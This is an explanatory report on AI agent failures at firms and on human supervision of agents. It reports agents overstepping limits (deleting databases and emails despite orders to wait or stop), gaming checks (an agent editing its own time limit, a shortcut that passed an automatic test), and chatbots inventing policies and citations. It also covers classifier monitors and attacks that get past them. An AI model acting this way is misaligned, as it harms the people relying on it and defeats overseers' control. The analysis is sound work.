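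People could lose data through the same gap. On April 13, eleven days before the loss at PocketOS, a Railway customer used the same API command to delete a volume, chose the wrong one of two, and lost a production database. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes the customer doing this personally and mentions no agent. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The case supports an argument like Amazon's about Kiro, that the access is dangerous no matter who uses it. It also means that a failure to understand AI can't fully explain why Railway's API had no delay.

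After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to cover those made through the API. This is a better safeguard than another written rule because it works even when the agent has misunderstood its task and nobody is watching. The delay doesn't help if an agent fills a database with wrong figures or sends the database to a stranger.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection service for AI tools, which replaces tokens stored on a developer's machine with short-lived ones and offers only a fixed set of actions. He overstates the protection when he claims that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The service limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still take a permitted action at the wrong moment.

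### The Swedish series that AI probably didn't delete

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarizes the story. Unnamed sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the finished episodes. The agent had supposedly erased the entire project, destroying many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said that it knew nothing about an AI agent.

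TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, soon denied that AI was to blame. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes her as saying that it wasn't an "AI agent that acted independently", but points out that this doesn't rule out AI altogether. Somebody might, for example, have run a command that an AI tool suggested. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that by October 19 TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved.

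Neither version comes first-hand from Mastiff, the production company. TV4 may also have preferred an explanation that made its supplier look careless rather than reckless. But TV4's investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources whose account nobody else has confirmed, and there is no public record of which agent it was, what task it had or what access it used. The story should therefore not count as a failure of an AI agent.

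No one disputes that the backup failed. Lindqvist said this was the main problem, because without a backup the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

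## What happened when firms used AI in place of an employee or an expert?

An engineer who lets an AI agent use her login gives it her access. A firm that gives AI part of an employee's job may also expect it to supply the employee's knowledge, caution and accountability, much of which job descriptions leave out. For example, a support worker who doesn't know a refund rule asks a colleague, and a consultant who cites a book has usually opened it. When AI does the work instead, the firm can lose these checks without removing any official safeguard, as the wholesaler in the invented example did when Dana's phone calls stopped.

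The best-known cases mostly involve chatbots and writing tools, not agents that carry out plans on their own. They are probably still relevant to agents, because Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types both in systems whose users took part at every step and in more independent systems. But a chatbot can do little beyond answering questions, so these cases may understate the damage an agent could do in the same job.

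### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto, then one back, and applied the day after buying the second. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

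The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

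The phrase "separate legal entity" came from Rivers, not the airline. The argument he recorded also covers human representatives. The airline gave no reason for it and may have made it only to avoid paying, so it is weak evidence that anyone at Air Canada thought a chatbot could be accountable in the way an employee is.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may have been an older program that repeated an answer somebody had typed in, which would make the mistake an ordinary website error.

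An employee unsure of the policy could have looked it up before answering. Apparently nobody had compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page. But employees don't always check the policy either. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the death, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee had explained when to apply for the fare.

The airline acknowledged the error on February 8, 2023, almost three months after the chatbot made it and three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The screenshot made the mistake much easier to prove than a bad answer over the phone would have been.

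Rivers awarded Moffatt C$10 too little because he put the total cost of the two tickets at C$1,630.36, when it was C$1,640.36, as Moffatt's calculation implied. Human experts' errors also go unnoticed sometimes, and a fair judgment of AI has to allow for that.

### Cursor's "Sam"

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, the coding tool whose agent would delete PocketOS's database a year later, found that switching between devices logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, an AI system replied under the name "Sam" and cited a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under this policy, and eWeek quotes the email as saying that "Cursor is designed to work with one device per subscription".

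Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He added that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

A human support worker who had never heard of a one-device rule would probably have asked somebody about the logouts. Asking would have got the customer an answer and alerted the engineers to the bug. Support staff routinely report faults this way, often without thinking of it as part of the job. Sam's invented policy gave customers a reason to stop complaining, so it could have kept the bug hidden for longer.

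Customers exposed the false policy within days by comparing their experiences on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor was lucky that its customers were programmers, who knew that a one-device rule made little sense for people who work on several machines. Customers of another kind of business, such as a gym, might have believed a similar false policy for months.

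The bot's human name may also have made customers less likely to question its answers, since people who know that a machine is answering have more reason to doubt it. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticized the company for not telling them. The company's own beliefs are less clear. Truell's phrase "front-line" suggests that he expected people to handle harder questions, but a bot that invents an answer is unlikely to pass the question on.

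### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth A$440,000, to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department was paying for human experts to give independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. It also quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, which contain no such paragraphs.

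In a letter published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said that near the end of the project, its team gave AI tools its list of sources and draft footnotes and asked them to complete the footnotes in the required style. The team also had AI shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks". A language model asked to complete a footnote may supply a plausible but wrong author or title, though someone who thinks of footnotes as a formatting chore would see little danger in the task.

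When a person writes a footnote, it usually means somebody has looked at the source. Reviewers rely on this, and most check only a sample of the references or just their style. Once software can produce a correctly formatted footnote to a book that doesn't exist, the format is no longer evidence that anyone has read the source.

Deloitte's own team was supposed to catch such errors. According to the letter, everyone on the project had been trained in the limits of AI and the importance of checking its output against the sources, and the team's review corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive wrote in a second letter that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", as quoted in amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. This later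 account, which suggests that the firm had not followed its own procedure, is probably closer to the truth, because it was more embarrassing and came after an internal investigation.

The department also had a chance to notice that some of the cited works did not exist. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that three days before the report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers. She had evidently tried the links, but references to nonexistent books had no links to try, and she did not ask in her list whether the cited works existed.

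An outsider, Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). On August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of errors. The supposed author of two of the cited books had confirmed that they did not exist.

Officials then checked the references one by one. They could not find many of the works, and they noticed that one genuine article, by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles, was credited to "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles". The check took patience but little expertise, and the department could have done it before publication if it had seen a reason to.

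The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations saw none partly because it didn't know how Deloitte had produced the footnotes. It had approved AI only for analyzing computer code. In a second release, *Documents released under FOI* (2025), the department complained that Deloitte had wrongly told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors, when "at no point" had anyone told it that AI was responsible. Deloitte corrected the claim on September 12, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

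Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. Rudge was not convinced, because the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. If a statement had come from a particular source, the corrected footnote should have cited that source. A new list of sources suggests that somebody looked for support after the statement was written.

The case is not a clear example of a failure caused by ignorance about AI, because Deloitte had taught its staff that AI output needs checking. Perhaps they did not apply the lesson because they thought they were only formatting, or because they were in a hurry. The timetable gave Deloitte one day to deal with the department's corrections before delivering the final version.

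### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bot's task was to triage incoming calls.

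The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But workers reported in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

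Both sides could have been right about the calls, because the bot may have handled 2,000 a week while the total number of calls grew by more than that. But even the bank's figure was weak grounds for cutting 45 jobs. If those employees all worked full time, 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day for each of them, which seems a light load for a call center.

The bank misjudged how much of the job the bot was doing. Employees on a phone line also handle calls that nobody planned for, which a calculation based on the average number of calls can easily leave out. The bank's mistake wasn't an oversight failure like Air Canada's, because nobody has reported that the bot gave customers wrong answers. Staff noticed the problem within weeks because they were still there to answer the phones, and they had a union that could take their complaint to a tribunal. If they had already left, fewer people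 could have told managers that the forecast was wrong.

### Klarna changes its mind, partly

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. According to Goldman, it backed away from replacing all its human agents in February 2025, after complaints that the chatbot made things up. Information Age reported later that year that Klarna had rehired some customer service staff.

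In an August article, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, Chum (2026) gave a different reason for the change: Klarna had found that it needed experts for complicated cases. The headline means "Klarna laid off 700 employees", but Klarna's figure of 700 measured the assistant's workload, not dismissals.

The two reasons point to different missing checks. If the chatbot invents answers, somebody has to check what it tells customers. If it handles only simple questions well, it has to detect the hard ones and hand them over. An experienced human agent does this without a rule, for instance when a customer asking about a late refund mentions that she never opened the account. Customers evidently noticed the invented answers before Klarna changed course, but it is unclear when managers first saw that complicated cases were going wrong.

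Klarna still uses AI for customer service. On November 17, 2026, it opened a new assistant to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*. The assistant helps with shopping, bookings and returns, and Klarna hopes it will handle other everyday requests. The company therefore seems to be extending AI to more routine work while relying on people for difficult cases, which is a smaller change than "Klarna brings back humans" suggests. It is unclear how many people Klarna now employs to answer customers.

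### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's shopping website had four serious outages in one week in March 2026. The longest lasted about six hours, during which customers could not check out or see prices. These outages were separate from the Kiro outage at Amazon's cloud division three months earlier.

Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

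Most large companies have old pages like this, and they do limited harm as long as people know which ones to ignore. A colleague may tell an engineer that the page describes a system the team replaced two years ago. If she reads it herself, she may notice the date or the name of someone who has left. An AI tool that turns the page into confident advice can remove these warning signs. The missing check was a colleague's knowledge of which documents to trust. Public accounts suggest that Amazon discovered the problem only after the change had disrupted the site.

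The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note cited a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

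The accounts conflict less on the number of incidents than they appear to, because Amazon counted outages during one week, while the note described a pattern that began in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could have had one AI-related outage that week and several more in the preceding months. Amazon also says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

The disagreement about the cause is clearer. Amazon says the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Those systems may explain why the damage was so large, but by Amazon's own account the engineer made the error by following an AI tool's advice. Amazon made much the same argument about Kiro.

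Accounts of Amazon's approval rules conflict. The Financial Times reported that, according to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and it specifically denied the sign-off rule to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact.

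Amazon apparently did tighten its rules. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, it introduced temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 important retail systems. If these measures covered all changes to those systems, Amazon could accurately deny having a special rule for AI, but that would not explain the note's sentence about AI-assisted changes. Perhaps Treadwell, the senior vice president who wrote the note, proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

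Ordinary engineering problems may have done more damage than bad advice from AI. OpenClawAI, a blog summarizing Business Insider's report on internal documents, links the AI tool Amazon Q to a March 2 incident that led to 120,000 lost orders. Three days later, a code deployment that skipped safety checks led to 6.3 million lost orders, which the blog does not attribute to AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes an account of the documents in which some failures happened because two-person approval was missing or had been bypassed.

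Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling a greater number of urgent incidents as a result, which Amazon disputes. The people who knew that the wiki was out of date may have been among those who left, but nobody has shown this.

If managers knew before the outages that safeguards for AI were incomplete, Amazon was accepting a risk and did not have an oversight gap in the strict sense. The note dates from after the outages, so it doesn't show that they knew.

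### Did any firm avoid these problems?

L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, is a promising example, though it kept its customer service advisers. An adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code. Now the adviser types a request and AI carries out the steps, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The adviser still decides whether the customer should have the discount, so the person who knows when a request looks odd remains involved. The 64% figure measures speed, not whether advisers make more or fewer mistakes.

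The Deloitte project may contain another example. The team used AI both to analyze the welfare system's code and to complete footnotes. For the code analysis, Deloitte wrote a proposal that set out the risks and how it would deal with them, and the department assessed the proposal and supplied the tool on its own computers. The footnotes, which must have seemed much less risky, went through no such process. No errors in the code analysis have become public, but that may be partly because few outsiders could check it, while anyone can look up a book cited in a footnote.

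In both examples, somebody had decided in advance which part of the work the AI would do. That is harder when a firm replaces a whole job, because it first has to find out what the person did beyond the job description. A firm could ask support staff to spend a month recording each time they consult a colleague, refuse a request or report a fault. The record would be incomplete, but the firm would probably discover several checks it did not know it had.

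Replacing the whole job may sometimes work well too. Roytburg notes that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed fewer people after cutting 4,000 support jobs. This may be a successful large-scale replacement, but the number of jobs cut doesn't show whether customers got correct answers afterwards. The published failures show that replacing a person can remove a check nobody had written down, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because firms whose chatbots answer well rarely make the news.

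## When does human supervision of an agent work?

After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second engineer's review for access to production systems. Many deployers likewise treat human review as a sufficient safeguard. For agents, this often means an *approval prompt*, a request for someone's consent before the agent takes an action. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86% of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

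People seem to supervise agents better when they make a few important decisions than when they make hundreds of small ones. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that approving every action works badly.

### Approving nearly everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests or the period they cover. In August 2026, it put the rate at 97%.

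A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. The number of requests is a better reason to doubt that people read each one. Anthropic reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

Suppose a developer receives 300 approval requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. If she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes two and a half hours. At five seconds each, it takes only 25 minutes, but she can hardly read a long command in that time, let alone work out what it would do. If she approves 97% of the requests, she refuses nine.

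Anthropic's experiment tested whether people notice the rare request they should refuse. The testers thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study and worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The developer with 300 prompts a day would reach 50 prompts in 80 minutes.

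The company gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a separate AI system, called a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual review doing badly. The testers also had little to lose, and someone whose own database was at risk would presumably be more careful. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

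Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

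Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A manager who believes the firm's engineers approve every action could therefore easily be wrong, leaving a gap in oversight.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they have evidently thought about it.

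### Do experienced users pay less attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

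Anthropic prefers the interpretation that people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent's work and step in when necessary. The interruptions give this some support, since the most common reason for them, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another interpretation is that people come to trust the agent and stop checking it.

However, an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the increase may also come from the change in settings, because users who turn approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

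Another weakness of the comparison is that people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning. Neither measure counts the mistakes that users missed, so the February data can't show whether supervision got better or worse. Each interpretation is probably true of some users.

An agent is also harder to watch on long tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch an agent closely for that long.

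Anthropic found less supervision of complex work among its business customers too. It examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

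Agents can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Asking helps only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also ran on a Claude model, and by its own account it guessed.

Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it benefits when customers let its agents run longer, but its August experiment supports the conclusion better than the February data do.

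### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

Passi and Singh visited a computational biology laboratory that gives coding agents ordinary research tasks to find out whether scientists would accept how the agents do them. Passi and Singh use the laboratory to illustrate three ways of supervising an agent: *steering* it before it starts, *monitoring* it while it works, and *auditing* its work afterwards.

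One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

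Reviewing steps takes time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents answered a question about which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them, much longer than most people would want to spend checking such a short answer.

A reviewer who knows the subject can sometimes find a quicker check. In a task about how flies walk, Ryo looked at a graph with one line for each front leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has already gone wrong. Similarly, the wholesaler in the invented example might want a daily list of every delivery record the agent edited, which would have included the forty ovens.

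Quick checks miss errors too. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video, and the graph will still look plausible.

Passi and Singh present Ryo's graph as an example of monitoring, but the team ran its agents and then examined their outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously. The fieldwork therefore offers little evidence about whether people can supervise an agent as it works.

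To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much of the method to put in its instructions. Short instructions left the agent to fill in the gaps, sometimes wrongly, but writing long ones meant that the scientists did much of the thinking themselves. The project's supervisor worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones. A firm has the same problem when it tries to write down what an experienced clerk knows.

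This was a single laboratory, staffed by experts whose job was to test agents. A busy accounts department would probably find the work harder.

A supervisor who doesn't have time to read an agent's steps could ask the agent to explain them. Passi and Singh consider this a poor substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They want the companies that build agents to provide records that people can use.

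### The inbox that kept emptying

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through a messaging app, to look through her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting emails anyway.

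Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent running out of room for its conversation replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. By her account, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction. Her test was sensible but too small to reveal this problem.

*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) describes the screenshot that Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down.

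Users could stop an OpenClaw task by message, but the software seems to have recognized only certain phrases. The release notes for a test version numbered February 24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that stop the agent. These closely match what Yue had typed, although the notes don't mention her. Any other message presumably went to the AI model as more conversation, and the model could misunderstand or ignore it.

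The updated list is longer, but a phrase works only if it is the whole message, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. "Stop" halts the task, but "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default the software passes it to the agent at the next opportunity instead. Most people would expect the longer message to work at least as well, and they're unlikely to check the manual while the agent is deleting their emails.

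Accounts of the damage differ. The researcher Kate Crawford says in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshot was to "trash" older messages that weren't on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

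This case involved one person's email, so it is weak evidence about how organizations supervise agents. It is also a poor example of ignorance about AI, because Yue understood agents far better than most deployers and had even removed all the instructions to be proactive that she could find. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. This rule was another instruction, like the one that had just failed. If the agent's access had allowed it to read emails but not delete them, Yue would not have needed to stop it.

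### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Firms increasingly use several agents together, which makes it less clear who should notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same AI model, then tested ways of making the teams safer.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had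 to decide how far to fall short of each.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With the two weakest models, the difference was about 5 points or less.

A second task was to build a news recommender that attracted readers without promoting misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

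Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, less likely to notice that it was missing cases, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers compared runs with the same amount of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points. On the news task, these behaviors explained much less of the gap.

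Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably: having the agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling each agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Even reviewers explicitly told to look for safety problems didn't eliminate the gap.

Appointing one agent as safety lead worked better. That agent was responsible for the finished system and was allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by about 26 points, although the effect was uneven with two of the models. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone added about 15 points, apparently because it made the agents more cautious rather than because they tested more.

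In ten consulting tasks, some ethically dubious, a similar combination of an ethics lead and a safety document also worked best for the model with the clearest gap.

The safety leads in these experiments were AI agents running on Anthropic's models. A human manager might do the job better or worse, and would certainly be slower. Still, the results suggest that telling everyone to look out for safety is a poor substitute for giving someone the job and the power to do it. In the firms of the 1970s, managers and data-processing staff each left the controls to the other, and nobody had both the job and the power to do it.

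### Limiting what an agent can do

Narrow permissions have less experimental evidence behind them, and the case for them comes mainly from incidents such as those at Replit and PocketOS. But a firm can test a permission limit by logging in as the agent and trying to get past it.

Limits on an agent have to be somewhere it can't change them. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

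Narrow permissions are also inconvenient. Users can run Claude Code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important, but Anthropic admits that somebody has to configure each new ability. Anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A developer in a hurry may well turn off the restrictions.

Supervision is easier when an agent's actions can be undone. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a classifier check, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can compare or restore them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions follows the same principle. Neither Anthropic nor Railway has published a trial showing how much damage its undo option prevents.

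If most actions are reversible, people can concentrate on the rest. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its business service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same proportion held for the developer with 300 approval prompts, she would need to think about two or three a day. The estimate came from an AI model that saw each action separately, so it may have missed some irreversible ones. A firm would also have to identify these actions in advance, which is difficult if the agent is wrong about what it is acting on. PocketOS's agent, for example, mistook what it was deleting for something in a test copy.

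### Who should check the agent?

Anthropic's classifier works partly because it sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic's engineers let it read those explanations and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on their test cases.

Anthropic's engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the code's history.

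Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found further weaknesses in auto mode by designing attacks on it. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed, including those Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier succeeded at a much easier task than the one AI reviewers failed at in the sepsis experiment. The classifier compares a single action with rules about what is dangerous and what the user has allowed. The reviewers had to judge whether one part of a program would make the whole program unsafe. An automated check may therefore be good at stopping an agent from deleting a database but poor at noticing subtle errors in the agent's work.

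Anthropic found in an experiment that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewing three important changes a week is a very different job from approving 300 commands a day. The experiment didn't test the slower kind of review, so the benefits of slower review are plausible but unproved.

Passi and Singh also want outsiders to check the deployer and the vendor. They recommend that organizations insist on access to logs and a right to independent assessment before adopting an agent, since the vendor may be less cooperative after an accident. GAO made a similar case for independent reviewers in 1976. Passi and Singh also want the people responsible for oversight to have paid time, training and the authority to halt the agent or cancel its credentials. These recommendations are sensible, but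 Passi and Singh did not compare firms that follow them with firms that don't.

### What the rules ask of deployers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

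The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can halt it, with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. OpenClaw's list of phrases would have been a poor way to let people halt the system, and a stream of 300 approval prompts would do little to keep them aware of automation bias.

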